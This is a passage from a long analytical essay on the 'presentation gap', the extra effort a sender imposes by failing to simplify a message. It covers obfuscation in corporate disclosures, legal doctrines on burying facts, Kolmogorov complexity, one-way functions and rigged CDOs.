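Asay, Libby and Rennekamp (2018) studied managers' choices more directly in *Firm performance, reporting goals, and language choices in narrative disclosures*, an experiment with experienced managers. The managers wrote less readable disclosures about bad news than about good news, but only when they had a stronger motive to make themselves look good.

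This counts against the idea that bad news is harder to read because it needs more explanation. If that were the whole reason, the difference should also have appeared without the stronger motive. But the result applies only to the news in the experiment. A real company's bad year can involve lawsuits, factory closures and talks with lenders, which all need some explanation.

Asay and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to managers trying to make good news more readable, rather than to managers making bad news obscure.

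This changes what we can conclude from comparing companies. Suppose an unpolished report takes 40 minutes to understand. A manager with good news spends an extra hour editing hers, which cuts the time to 30 minutes. A manager with bad news skips that editing and adds one confusing paragraph, so his takes 41. Comparing the two reports suggests 11 minutes of obfuscation, but the bad-news report takes only one minute longer than an unpolished one.

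If the budget allows an hour of polishing, and that hour would have cut the bad-news report to 31 minutes, the presentation gap is ten minutes. Leaving out the confusing paragraph would have saved only one of those minutes. The test therefore treats a failure to polish the same as deliberate confusion. That may be right for a company that polishes its good news every year, because it has shown that it has the skill and the time.

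Asay and colleagues found that the managers in the experiment also wrote differently about poor performance in ways the Fog index doesn't measure. They tried to put it in a better light by focusing more on the future, explaining what had caused it, and using more passive voice and fewer personal pronouns. Explaining can therefore be a tactic, and when a disappointing report discusses the weather and exchange rates at length, its length may come from the bad news or from the manager's wish to blame something else.

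Layout matters as well. Tippie College of Business' *Professor Scott Asay's research unveils formatting tricks in earnings disclosures* describes a later study of press releases from companies whose performance changed notably between fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Companies with great news put important figures in headlines and bullet points. Li's program deleted headings before scoring a report, so its scores would not have reflected this.

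### Complex reports on very good news

Aghamolla and Smith sorted companies' quarterly announcements from 1994 to 2019 into ten groups, from the worst share-price reaction to the best, and averaged the difficulty of the reports in each group. On several measures, the reports were hardest to read in the groups with the worst and best reactions. If managers polished good news, the best results should have come in the clearest reports instead. But the differences between groups were very small. Average Fog varied by only about 0.15 points, equivalent to less than half a word per sentence.

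Their model explains the pattern with a manager who has to say something about, for example, a new technology. She has three kinds of disclosure to choose from:

- A simple one gives general projections, which all investors understand.
- A complex and informative one gives the technical details, which only sophisticated investors understand.
- An obfuscated one contains technical details that are largely irrelevant.

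In Aghamolla and Smith's model, everyone can see whether a disclosure is simple or complex, but only sophisticated investors can tell the two kinds of complex disclosure apart. The model also assumes that a manager can't add information without adding complexity. Aghamolla and Smith focus on cases where the average investor learns more from the technical details than from the projections, either because many investors are sophisticated or because simplifying loses a lot of information.

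A manager gives the technical details when her news is excellent, because she wants the strongest possible reaction, and obfuscates when it is terrible, because she wants the weakest. When her news is in between, she keeps her disclosure simple. If it is only moderately bad, obfuscating would weaken the reaction to it, but sophisticated investors would notice and assume that she had something terrible to hide. The same reasoning leads to unravelling in the number game, but here the unravelling is incomplete because some managers in the model have no choice about how they disclose.

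In one equilibrium, which always exists, share prices rise on average after complex disclosures and fall after simple ones. A second equilibrium, in which prices fall on average after complex disclosures, can exist when the average investor learns about as much from the simple disclosure as from the informative one. An investor therefore can't know whether complexity is a bad sign without knowing how much she could have learned from a simple disclosure.

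In this model, the two kinds of complex disclosure differ in their presentation gap. The gap is zero for informative disclosures, which nobody can simplify without losing content, and positive for obfuscated ones, where a simple disclosure would have told investors more with less effort. Most studies since Li's have looked only for a linear relation between difficulty and performance, which mixes the two kinds together.

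The model also implies that improving simple disclosure formats can lead to more obfuscation, because the more a simple disclosure can reveal, the more a manager with moderately bad news wants to avoid it.

Aghamolla and Smith's data fit the model but don't test its explanation very strictly. The pattern remained after they controlled for complexity that managers can't choose, and it was stronger in companies with many institutional shareholders, who are presumably more sophisticated. But they used the share-price reaction to measure how good the manager's news was, and investors may have been reacting partly to the language itself.

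### A shorter version from a language model

All of these methods infer the simpler version from other texts. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, had a language model write one. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind early versions of ChatGPT, a sample of earnings calls and of managers' written discussions of results from 2009 to 2020. The model summarised each document without using outside information. They defined bloat as the share of the length that the summary removed:

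bloat = (original length − summary length) / original length

A 10,000-word document with a 3,000-word summary has a bloat of 0.7, because the summary is 70% shorter. Kim and colleagues withdrew their paper on bloat in October 2025, after a co-author could not reproduce key results with the method it describes, so its statistical findings are not reliable evidence. The paper had reported that bloat was higher when companies made losses, and that it was associated with less efficient prices and more information asymmetry.

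The method still deserves attention because language models can now produce a shorter version of almost any document with little effort. The main example was a Disney earnings call from November 2022, which had the highest bloat of any Disney call in the sample. The summary kept the streaming losses and left out the chief executive's account of a family visit to Disneyland, which few investors would miss.

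Yet a summary doesn't keep the same content in Simon's sense, since nobody could rebuild the original from it. Kim and colleagues used a narrower standard. They assumed that a busy investor mainly wants to know whether the news is good or bad, which they measured by counting positive and negative words. They reported that summaries were more positive than the originals when the news was good and more negative when it was bad, perhaps because the model cut cautious statements that contained little information.

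Some cautious statements are informative, however. Suppose a company writes, "We expect to repay the loan in March, provided that the sale of our Leeds factory goes through." A summary might leave out the condition about the sale. A casual shareholder may not care, but for the lender the condition is the most important part of the sentence. The simplified text about lung disease had a similar problem.

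Kim and colleagues used share prices to argue that the summaries kept what mattered. They reported that the summaries' tone explained price movements around the disclosure better than the originals' did. Even if this result had held up, it would have shown only that the summaries kept what moved prices in those few days. A paragraph about pension costs ten years from now could be essential to some readers but have no visible effect on the price that week.

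Kim and colleagues also reported that the summaries were slightly less readable than the originals. If a reader takes twice as long over each word of a 3,000-word summary as over each word of the 10,000-word original, the summary takes as much effort as 6,000 words of the original. She then saves only 40 percent of the effort, although the bloat is 70 percent. To estimate the presentation gap, researchers would have to test both versions on the intended readers.

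A company can avoid most of the argument over whether simplifying a report loses content by putting a summary at the front of the full report. An investor who wants only the main points can stop after the summary, but only if she trusts it. If she suspects that the company left bad news out of the summary and put it deep in the report, she still has to read the full report.

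## Legal duties to spare the reader work

An investor who has to search a full report for bad news is doing work the company could have done for her. The law usually accepts this as long as the report contains the information. In their book *Incomprehensible!* (2019), Wendy Wagner and Will Walker argued that senders should have a general duty to make themselves understood. Some narrower rules already shift part of the work to the sender.

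### Making the speaker pay for confusion

Walker and Wagner complain that the law punishes people for withholding information but seldom for making it unusable. Their *Information overload in the legal sphere* (2019) gives several examples. Inventors with weak inventions have a better chance of getting a patent if they write convoluted applications, because patent examiners have little time. Chemical manufacturers bear almost no responsibility for explaining the hazards of their products. The US Congress has intricate procedures for passing a bill, but none requires that other members be able to understand it.

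Each of these is a comprehension asymmetry, and Wagner proposes reforming such areas of law in three steps:

1. Identify the audience that the information is meant for.
2. Find out whether the speaker is better able than that audience to process the information, but disinclined to do so.
3. If the current law gives the speaker too little reason to be clear, change it.

The speaker would then have to show that the audience can reasonably understand the key message. A speaker who can't show this would "bear all the consequences" of the misunderstanding. If a household misread the water company's letter and overpaid, for example, the company would bear the loss.

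Like the presentation gap, this proposal specifies a receiver, the "reasonable or median" member of the audience, and doesn't depend on whether the speaker meant to confuse anyone. But it compares the speaker's ability with the audience's, whereas the presentation gap compares the message with an easier one. Wagner also leaves open how much work a speaker must do and how much difficulty an audience must accept. The term "key message" is vague too, so the water company's lawyers could still argue that it includes the legal definition of "occupier".

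Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Wagner thinks detailed rules about wording fail because a speaker who wants to confuse people can obey them and then put the required text inside a longer, more complicated one. If speakers are penalised for misunderstandings, they have a reason to look for the easiest version themselves, so no court needs to work out what it would have been. Courts would still need to measure the misunderstandings. In her reply to critics in The Regulatory Review, Wagner suggests the law professor Lauren Willis's "consumer confusion audits", which would find and penalise failures of communication.

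A shorter text isn't always better. In the same reply, Wagner counts the US tax agency's guidance as incomprehensible if the agency simplifies it so much that taxpayers miss details they need.

### Hard texts and hard decisions

Omri Ben-Shahar, whose experiment with Adam Chilton found no benefit from simplifying a privacy policy, thinks Wagner and Walker have misidentified the obstacle. In *The Elusive Pursuit of Comprehensibility* (2020), he agrees that people can't use most legally required disclosures, but he blames "the complexity of decisions and choices", which better drafting can't remove. A lender can give borrowers less to understand and remember, but may then leave out something they need. People still borrow badly even though an annual percentage rate expresses the cost of a loan in one number.

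Ben-Shahar asks how anyone could simplify a clause from eBay, a company that he thinks really does try to be clear. The clause gives eBay a "perpetual, irrevocable, royalty-free, sublicensable (through multiple tiers) right" over its users' intellectual property, and also calls this right worldwide and non-exclusive. Most of this can go into ordinary words:

> We can use what you post anywhere in the world, forever, without paying you. You can't take this permission back. We can pass this permission on to other companies, and they can pass it on too. You can still give the same permission to anyone else.

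The original wording made the clause hard to understand. "Use what you post" tells someone selling a second-hand bicycle roughly what she is giving away, though a lawyer would object that it is less exact. Ben-Shahar is right that rewording the clause doesn't settle whether she should accept it, because that depends on what eBay is likely to do with her photographs and whether another site offers better terms.

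Wagner replies that much of the complexity isn't inherent in the transaction. She cites Oren Bar-Gill, who found that US consumers faced more than ten million combinations of mobile phone plans and add-ons, and concluded that some of this complexity was strategic. This is a good answer to Ben-Shahar, but it goes beyond presentation. The presentation gap takes the content as given, and no rewriting would make ten million combinations easy to compare. A phone company could therefore make the choice itself confusing, then publish the clearest possible guide to its plans and have a gap of zero. If it had to pay for its customers' mistakes, its cheapest solution might be to sell fewer plans.

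To find out whether the text or the decision is the obstacle, researchers would have to vary them separately. Suppose they ask borrowers to pick the cheaper of two loans, and get these invented results:

| Share who pick the cheaper loan | Lender's text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| The loans differ in one fee | 60% | 90% |
| The loans differ in fees, penalties and future interest rates | 55% | 60% |

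When the loans differ in one fee, rewriting the text raises the share by 30 points even though the decision is the same, so the text is the main obstacle. When they differ in several ways, rewriting helps much less, which suggests that the decision is the obstacle. But a weak result doesn't rule out a better rewrite, such as a table showing the total cost for three typical borrowers. Evidence for Wagner's side is therefore easier to find than evidence for Ben-Shahar's, because one successful rewrite proves that the original was harder than it had to be.

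Some evidence already exists. In the privacy experiment by Bucher and colleagues, people made worse decisions when the wording was long-winded, even though the decision was the same. *Plain English Disclosure* (1997), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), also mentions that Citibank's lawsuits to collect debts dropped considerably after it started using a plain-English loan agreement. This is weaker evidence, since the bank may have changed other things at the same time.

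These results count against a stronger claim in an earlier essay by Ben-Shahar. According to the essay's abstract, which appears in Public Citizen's *Ben-Shahar Reviews Boilerplate*, contracts with long fine print are no more baffling to consumers than any alternative.

Ben-Shahar's best evidence is that many labels pass comprehension tests in the laboratory but fail to inform people in real markets. This suggests that the wording wasn't the main problem, at least for anyone who read it carefully. But it doesn't show that the decision was too complex, because shoppers may never have looked at the label, or a salesperson may have distracted them from it. Researchers could ask people who chose badly what the label said. Anyone who can repeat it accurately must have had trouble with something other than reading it.

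### Comparing burdens in a lawsuit

Before a trial in a US federal court, each side can send the other written questions, called interrogatories. Under Rule 33(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party may answer by handing over its business records only if the burden of working out the answer from them is "substantially the same for either party". It must also identify the records in enough detail for the other side to find them as readily as the answering party could.

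The option to answer an opponent's questions by producing records dates from 1970 and spares parties expensive research in their own files. The court in *Thomason v. Leiter* (1971) warned that parties could not use it to impose "a mass of records" on whoever had asked the question. The North Carolina Bar Association's *Don't Let Your Opponent Bury You Under a Mountain of Business Records*, which discusses a similar state rule, gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who arrives to inspect an opponent's records and finds 200 unlabelled boxes in a storage room.

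Suppose a wholesaler's opponent in a lawsuit asks how many crates the wholesaler sold to each customer in 2012. The invoices identify customers by codes that the wholesaler's bookkeeper knows by heart, so she could work out the answer in five hours, while the opponent's lawyers would need forty. The wholesaler therefore has to answer. If the invoices gave the customers' names and both sides needed forty hours, the wholesaler could hand over the invoices instead.

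A written answer would still save the lawyers almost forty hours. With a budget of forty hours, the presentation gap would also be almost forty hours, and the wholesaler would fail the test. Rule 33(d) excuses the wholesaler because writing the answer would take it as long as the answer would save the lawyers. This is close to setting the budget by weighing the sender's effort against the reader's. The water company might do the same for ten thousand households, but here there is only one reader.

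In practice, courts consider how much research the question requires, what the records are like and how well the answering party knows them, and nobody measures the hours of work involved.

In a lawsuit over the US Postal Service's sponsorship of Lance Armstrong's cycling team, Armstrong argued that the Postal Service had profited from the deal. The government therefore asked him to state the value of the resulting media coverage, staff morale, sales and public image. He cited pages from his expert's report, then added that further information "may also be located" in other documents and that the government could work out the answer about as easily as he could. The list he attached included 222 transcripts of testimony and hundreds of other documents, identified only by serial number.

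In *United States ex rel. Landis v. Tailwind Sports Corp* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave six reasons for rejecting Armstrong's use of a list of documents to answer the government's questions. One was that finding the answers would be harder for the government than for Armstrong, because the questions were about his own arguments. A sales record may show that a customer bought stamps, but not whether Armstrong planned to argue that the sponsorship led to the sale. Most of the listed documents had also come from the government, so it would have had to search its own files to work out his arguments.

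The judge, Christopher Cooper, noted that Armstrong had already discussed the same issues more fully in a motion to the court. This was good evidence that he could have given a better answer with little extra work. Cooper gave him a week to answer in full, citing only specific pages of expert reports. If he didn't, he might be unable to use the evidence at trial.

An antitrust case against potato growers and their cooperatives shows how much help a party has to give when answering a request for information. The buyers who sued asked for membership lists, meeting records and sales figures. Several defendants told them to search a database. One grower pointed to a range of about 17,500 serial numbers and suggested two search terms.

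In *In re Fresh and Process Potatoes Antitrust Litigation* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ordered the defendants to say where the relevant records were and explain how to read them. The defendants had already written such an explanation for the court, which said they should have given it to the buyers. But the court did not make them compile the figures, so the buyers had to add up the figures in the sales records themselves.

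Courts sometimes accept records as an answer. In *Mid-America Facilities, Inc. v. Argonaut Insurance* (1978), the court allowed an insurer to offer its records in response to seven questions.

### Judging the document without comparing costs

US securities law also has a "buried facts" doctrine, under which a company can mislead shareholders with a document that contains all the facts. Judge Rosenn explained in *Werner v. Werner* (2001) that the doctrine applies when a company hides a fact in a long document, or scatters it in pieces so that a reasonable shareholder wouldn't see what they add up to. He cited a 200-page merger statement that said on page 2, in bold type, that an adviser considered the deal fair, but left important information about the adviser's lack of independence in the appendices.

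Courts apply the doctrine by looking at what the company published, not by comparing the company's effort with the shareholders'. *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (Greco, 2017) describes *Vento v. Curry*, a Delaware case in which a company needed its shareholders' approval to issue shares for a takeover. The company's financial adviser stood to earn fees from helping to finance the deal, but the company hadn't stated the amount. One filing listed $14.025 million in financing fees. Another, from a few months earlier, disclosed about a hundred pages in that an affiliate of the adviser was providing 40 percent of the loans. The company argued that shareholders could multiply the two figures and get about $5.6 million. The court stopped the vote because shareholders could expect to find such information "in plain English in one place".

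The managers in the Werner case had more success with a similar argument. Werner, a family company that made ladders, had given managers shares but kept the right to buy them back for their value at the time of sale minus their value when the managers received them. Before a sale of most of the company in 1997, the managers planned to cancel this right. The company told shareholders about the plan, but not how much the managers would gain.

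Suppose the managers had received 10,000 shares worth $600 each in 1993 and 10,000 worth $800 each in 1994, and that every share was worth $2,500 in 1997. The company could have bought them all back for

(2,500 − 600) × 10,000 + (2,500 − 800) × 10,000 = $36 million

Without the right to buy at this price, it would have to pay $50 million, so the managers would gain $14 million. These numbers are invented, but Rosenn's opinion sets out the same calculation. The court held that the company didn't have to state the managers' gain, because shareholders could have worked it out from old annual reports.

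The companies in both cases could have stated the result in one sentence, so the presentation gap was positive. The outcomes depended on how important the fact was and where shareholders could be expected to look for it. Greco reconciles several Delaware decisions in this way. Two weeks before *Vento*, a judge in the same court had accepted a 319-page filing as disclosure of an adviser's shareholding. The adviser had a larger stake in its own client than in the company on the other side of the deal, so there was no material conflict of interest. The court also thought that shareholders could reasonably look for the stake in that kind of filing.

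The SEC's plain-English rule, Rule 421(d), is more concerned with style. It covers the parts of a prospectus that investors are most likely to read, namely the cover pages, the summary and the section on risks. A prospectus is the document in which a company offers shares or bonds for sale, so the rule doesn't apply to annual reports like those in Li's study. Since October 1998, companies have had to follow six principles substantially in these parts:

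- short sentences
- definite, concrete, everyday language
- active voice
- complex material set out in tables or bullet points where possible
- no legal jargon or very technical business vocabulary
- no multiple negatives

Studies of readability scores suggest that a company could satisfy most of this list and still be hard to understand. The SEC's examples also show how easily simplifying a text can change its content. In its 1997 proposal, the SEC rewrote a passage in which a company attributed its losses partly to "certain significant, non-cash accounting charges" from acquisitions. In the rewrite, the company was writing off goodwill from ten acquisitions, meaning the amount it had paid for those businesses beyond the value of their identifiable assets. This is clearer partly because it contains more information. The SEC says that the rewrite is based on an analysis of the whole prospectus,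 so it isn't strictly a simpler version of the original passage.

The SEC considered costs when it adopted the rule, but only for companies in general. Its *Plain English Disclosure* (1998) describes a trial in which more than 75 companies volunteered to write plainly. The SEC asked nine of them about the cost, and six replied. Four had spent 10 percent longer on writing, and one had spent 15 percent longer. The sixth estimated 75 percent longer, though its lawyers put the figure at 200 percent.

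The SEC estimated from these answers that the cost of legal and technical writing would rise by about 15 percent. Such writing is about 48 percent of the work on a registration statement, so the total cost would rise by about 7 percent in the first year. Two companies also reported spending 12 and 20 percent less time on investors' questions. Six volunteers are too few for a reliable estimate, especially when one had costs so different from the others'. The rule has no exemption for a company whose rewrite would take three times as long.

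### When nothing simpler exists

A sender can hardly prove that nobody could have written an easier version, because it would have to rule out every other way of presenting the content. A critic can disprove the claim by producing one easier version. None of these rules requires the sender to prove this, but they deal with the problem differently.

Under Rule 33(d), raw records are enough if they are the only source of the answer and finding it in them would be equally burdensome for both sides. In *Atlanta Fixture & Sales Co. v. Bituminous Fire & Marine Insurance* (1970), the court accepted records on this basis, but added that the other side could come back if the answers turned out to exist "in more convenient form". The court in the potato case also said that a party should hand over any summaries it already has. Both courts read "available" in close to the most lenient way, counting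 only a version that the sender already has or knows of. This reading may discourage a company that expects a lawsuit from preparing summaries.

The court in the potato case also said that it couldn't compel an answer that didn't exist, but that a party with no further information had to say so clearly. A party that offers records has to show that they contain the answer if the other side objects. Armstrong said that information "may" be in the records, which wasn't enough.

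Rule 421(d) allows some difficulty to remain. If technical terms are unavoidable, the SEC tells companies to make every effort to explain them at first use. If a company can't adequately summarise a contract's wording, it should include the wording and explain it. When a company asks the SEC to let its offering go ahead sooner, the staff consider whether it has made a "bona fide effort" to write plainly. A company with a truly complex product can meet this standard by making that effort. Investors don't have to prove anything, because the staff check the document before the sale.

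The buried facts doctrine hardly addresses irreducible complexity, because a company can nearly always move an important fact to the front, even if the rest of the document has to stay long. But a shareholder who sues must show that the disclosure was inadequate, often without seeing the company's internal documents. The Werner shareholders learned about board minutes on a possible sale only because the company had produced them in another lawsuit. The minutes concerned a different claim, but a clearer draft that a company had rejected would be just as hard for outsiders to find.

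Wagner's proposal requires the speaker to show that the audience can understand the message, which the speaker can at least test on readers. But the hospital described at the beginning, which tried several shorter versions of its instructions for a blood-thinning drug, might find that many patients still misunderstood the best one. Wagner's second step seems to exempt the hospital because it was willing to do the work. If the hospital had to bear all the consequences anyway, it would be held responsible for mistakes that better instructions could not have prevented.

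Wagner mentions strict liability (liability without fault) as a possible way to make speakers communicate well. This could make sense even for the hospital, because it can do more than rewrite the letter, such as having a nurse phone each patient with that day's dose. Ben-Shahar would also look beyond disclosure when people can't understand even the clearest text, though he doubts that making speakers responsible for comprehension will work.

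## Data that may have no shorter description

Mathematicians can sometimes reason about all possible descriptions of a string of digits at once, because "the same content" can mean exactly the same string. Nobody can go through every letter a hospital might write about a blood-thinning drug.

One file contains the first million binary digits of pi, and another records a million coin flips as zeros and ones. Neither shows any obvious pattern. A sender could replace the first file with a program of a few hundred characters that calculates pi, but the only obvious way to send the second is to copy it out.

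The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. If the pi program has 300 characters of eight bits each, K for the first file is at most 2,400 bits. K is never much larger than the length of the string, because a program can always contain the string and print it.

K depends on the programming language, but only up to a limit. Suppose a string has a 2,400-bit program in one language, and an interpreter for that language takes 100,000 bits to write in another. The interpreter followed by the program is a description in the second language, so K there is at most 102,400 bits. The extra 100,000 bits stay the same however long the string is, so they hardly matter for a huge file but could matter a great deal for a one-page message. (The length of a proof can depend much more strongly on the language.)

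If we measure the receiver's extraction effort by the number of bits she has to receive, and put no limit on the sender's resources, then the presentation gap of a file is its length minus its Kolmogorov complexity. For the pi file, the gap is at least 997,600 bits.

### Most strings can't be shortened much

There are 16 strings of four bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 shorter ones, counting the empty string. Each program outputs at most one string, so at least one of the 16 has no program shorter than itself.

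The same argument works for any length n. The number of programs shorter than n − c bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1

and there are 2ⁿ strings of length n. So fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a description that saves more than c bits. For c = 20, that is less than one in a million. The file of coin flips is therefore almost certainly incompressible, give or take 20 bits.

But this conclusion depends on knowing about the coin. A receiver who sees only the file can't reach that conclusion, because the pi file would look just as random to her.

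### Why no program can find the shortest description

Bertrand Russell published a paradox, which he attributed to an Oxford librarian, G. G. Berry, about "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters". Such an integer must exist, because there are only finitely many phrases of under sixty letters. Yet the quoted phrase has 57 letters and seems to define that integer.

In English, one can escape the paradox by objecting that "definable" is vague. A programming language has no such vagueness, so the paradox becomes a proof. Suppose a program calculates K(x) for every string x. A second program could use it to go through all strings, from the shortest upwards, and print the first one whose K is at least two million bits. Such a string exists, by the counting argument.

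Suppose the calculator and the search instructions together take up a million bits. Writing the number two million in binary takes another 21. The second program is then 1,000,021 bits long, yet it prints a string that no program under two million bits can print, which is a contradiction. A longer calculator leads to the same contradiction if the target number is large enough. So no program can calculate K for every string. No program can find the shortest description of every string either, because the length of that description is K.

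Running every program shorter than a string won't always show whether one of them outputs it, because some programs never stop and there is no general way to tell which ones. After a year of searching, the best description found so far might be the shortest, or a shorter program that will output the string might still be running.

### Who can prove what

Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a sender can almost never prove that a particular file has no shorter description. His theorem applies to formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules in which a computer can check every proof. The system has to be consistent and strong enough to prove what programs do, step by step.

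Suppose a program searches all possible proofs in such a system until it finds a proof that a specific string has no description shorter than 60,000 bits, then prints that string. If the proof checker and the search take 50,000 bits and the number 60,000 takes 16, the program is 50,016 bits long. If it found such a proof, the program itself would be a description of the string shorter than 60,000 bits. The system could prove this by following the program's steps, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof for any string.

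The same system may be able to prove, by the counting argument, that nearly all million-bit strings need more than 999,900 bits to describe, even though it cannot prove that any particular one needs even 60,000. Someone could add an axiom that the coin-flip file is incompressible and then prove this in one line, but a receiver who doubted the sender would have no reason to accept the axiom.

An accuser can prove that a file has a shorter description by producing one. If she suspects that the file contains pi, she can run the 300-character program and compare its output with the file. A match is proof, however she came to think of the program. The sender of the coin flips has no comparable way to prove that his file has no shorter description. An accuser's failure to find one proves little, because someone else might find one later.

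A rule that made senders prove that their data has no shorter description would convict people who honestly sent random data. The burden of proof has to be on the accuser, even though some guilty senders will escape.

### What a budget changes

The presentation gap avoids this difficulty because it depends only on what the sender could have produced with a limited amount of computation. Suppose the sender can try every program of up to 30 bits, stopping each one after a million steps. There are about two billion such programs, so a computer that performs a billion steps a second would finish in 25 days. The step limit cuts off programs that never stop, so the question has a definite answer.

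But 30 bits is less than four characters of text. The same search over programs of up to 40 bits would take about 70 years, and searching for a 2,400-bit program for pi is infeasible. A sender who recognised the digits could write that program in minutes. So the presentations available to a sender depend much more on what he knows than on how long his computer runs.

Making the test computable means that it now measures what the sender could do rather than a property of the string. A gap of zero means only that this sender could not have found anything shorter within this budget. The pi file might pass if an office clerk sent it and fail if a number theorist did. A 300-character program is also weaker proof for the accuser, because it shows that a shorter description exists but not that the clerk could have found it.

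### Is there a faster way to search?

Trying every program is too slow to be practical, but a faster method might exist. To study whether one does, computer scientists limit how long the programs can run. Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. Kᵗ is computable because a search can stop each program after t(n) steps.

Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that the difficulty of computing Kᵗ is tied to the existence of cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplication is a candidate. Working out that 7019 × 5683 = 39,888,977 takes a minute, but recovering the two factors from the product takes much longer, and the difference grows rapidly with the number of digits.

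In what follows, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It may use random numbers. Liu and Pass proved that these statements are equivalent:

1. One-way functions exist. That is, some function is efficient to compute, but every efficient algorithm's chance of reversing it eventually falls below 1/q(n) for every polynomial q.
2. For some polynomial t, Kᵗ is "mildly hard-on-average". That is, there is a polynomial p such that every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings, once n is large enough.
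3. For all constants d > 0 and ε > 0, and every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n, it is mildly hard on average even to estimate Kᵗ to within d log n bits.

Liu and Pass get from the second statement to the first by constructing a function that takes a number ℓ and a long string. The function runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t(n) steps, then outputs ℓ and the result. Reversing the function for a given ℓ and x means finding an ℓ-bit program that outputs x in that time. Anyone who could usually do this could try ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first ℓ that worked would be Kᵗ(x). So if Kᵗ is hard to compute, the function must be hard to reverse.

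The other direction uses pseudorandom generators, which exist if one-way functions do. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string (the seed) into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. The seed and the generator's code together are a short description of the longer string, so an algorithm that computed Kᵗ for every string could tell these outputs from random strings. But the outputs are rare, so an algorithm could be right about most strings and wrong about all of these. Liu and Pass solved this with a generator that lengthens its seed only slightly, so its outputs make up a larger share of all strings.

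If someone always guesses that the shortest description of a random million-bit string is a million bits long, they will be within 40 bits of the truth for all but about one string in a trillion. Estimating the length is difficult because of the rare strings that have much shorter descriptions, which are the ones an accuser wants to find.

### A string grown from a secret seed

A sender can make such rare strings on purpose. Suppose an online casino publishes a million roulette results, with 0 for red and 1 for black, to show that its wheel is fair, but it produced them with a generator from a secret 256-bit seed. If the generator's code takes 10,000 bits, the casino knows it could have sent 10,256 bits instead of a million with no extra work. The presentation gap is 989,744 bits.

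The customers can count the reds and look for repeated sequences, but if the generator is secure, no efficient test will distinguish its results from those of a real wheel. Niroula points out in *certified randomness* that anyone can hand over pseudorandom numbers and claim they came from a quantum source. If the seed leaked, anyone could quickly confirm that the results came from the generator by running it and comparing the output.

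In *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*, Zimand (2024) makes this kind of example part of a theorem. Suppose a computer flips a coin, and on heads it grows an n-bit string from a seed of at most n^⅓ bits, while on tails it outputs n random bits. For a million-bit string, the seed would have at most 100 bits. A method that compressed most of these strings almost as far as possible would show which ones came from seeds, because those strings would shrink to a tiny fraction of their length. Zimand proves that one-way functions exist if and only if there is some efficient way of producing strings for which every efficient compressor falls well short of the optimum more than one percent of the time.

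So the sender may have a short description that an accuser can't find. Keeping it secret isn't necessarily dishonest. The casino has a good reason to hide the seed while people are still betting, since anyone who had it could predict the next result. Encryption is the extreme case. In *Kolmogorov complexity and cryptography*, Muchnik (2011) studies messages that are informative only to a reader who already has a particular string.

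All of this depends on one-way functions, which nobody has proved to exist. They can't exist if P = NP, which would mean that whenever a computer can check solutions to a problem quickly, it can also find them quickly. In early November, Fortnow (2026) still listed P versus NP in *Another Step Towards Optiland* among the problems AI had not solved. AI had refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October, but one-way functions only require difficulty that grows faster than every polynomial, which can be less than exponential. Later in November, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption, although the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI companies had important unpublished results.

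If one-way functions turned out not to exist, Liu and Pass's theorem implies that efficient algorithms could compute Kᵗ for nearly all strings, at least for infinitely many lengths. This would help people who accuse a sender of obfuscation.

### Short descriptions that are slow to unpack

A short description may be of little use to the receiver if it takes too long to run. In the 1980s, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this that he called logical depth. In a simple version, the depth of a string is the running time of the fastest program that outputs it and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program. The extra s bits are allowed because the shortest program may be needlessly slow, and a program a few bits longer might run far faster.

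A deep string has a short description, but every short description takes a long time to run. The coin-flip file has little depth. Its shortest description is about as long as the file, so a program that prints the file is about as short as any that produces it, and it runs almost instantly. A million zeros also have little depth.

A probable example is a table that gives the winner, with best play, of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. A short program containing the rules of chess and a method of working backwards from checkmate can generate the table, but this takes a powerful machine months, and the table fills terabytes. A player with the table can look up a position in a moment, while a player with only the program might have to repeat most of the computation.

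The program is by far the better presentation if D counts bits, but the table is if D counts the player's time. Like the water company's one-line formula, the program is short but takes longer to use.

### Derivatives with hidden bad loans

A seller of financial products may also hold a secret that makes a public document easy to decode. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a bank that owns many groups of similar loans, such as loans to borrowers from one region with similar credit scores. In the paper's simplest model, each loan in a good group defaults with probability one half, and every loan in a bad group is certain to default. Only the bank knows which groups are bad, though buyers know how likely each possible number of bad groups is.

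The bank packages the loans into collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. The simplest kind pays a fixed amount unless too many of its loans default, in which case it pays nothing. Everyone can see which loans are in which CDO.

Suppose there are 4,000 groups of 100 loans, and 80 groups are bad. The bank makes 1,000 CDOs, each with 400 loans from different groups, and a CDO fails if more than 230 of its loans default. If the bank distributes the loans at random, each CDO gets about eight bad loans, and about four of the 1,000 CDOs fail on average. If the bank instead puts 60 bad loans into each of 100 CDOs and spreads the rest over the others, about 49 CDOs fail, although the loans are the same.

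Sixty loans are enough because the number of defaults in a CDO normally varies by only about ten either way. In general, a seller can rig a CDO of D loans to fail (a "booby trap", as Arora and colleagues call it) by controlling only a few times √D of the loans.

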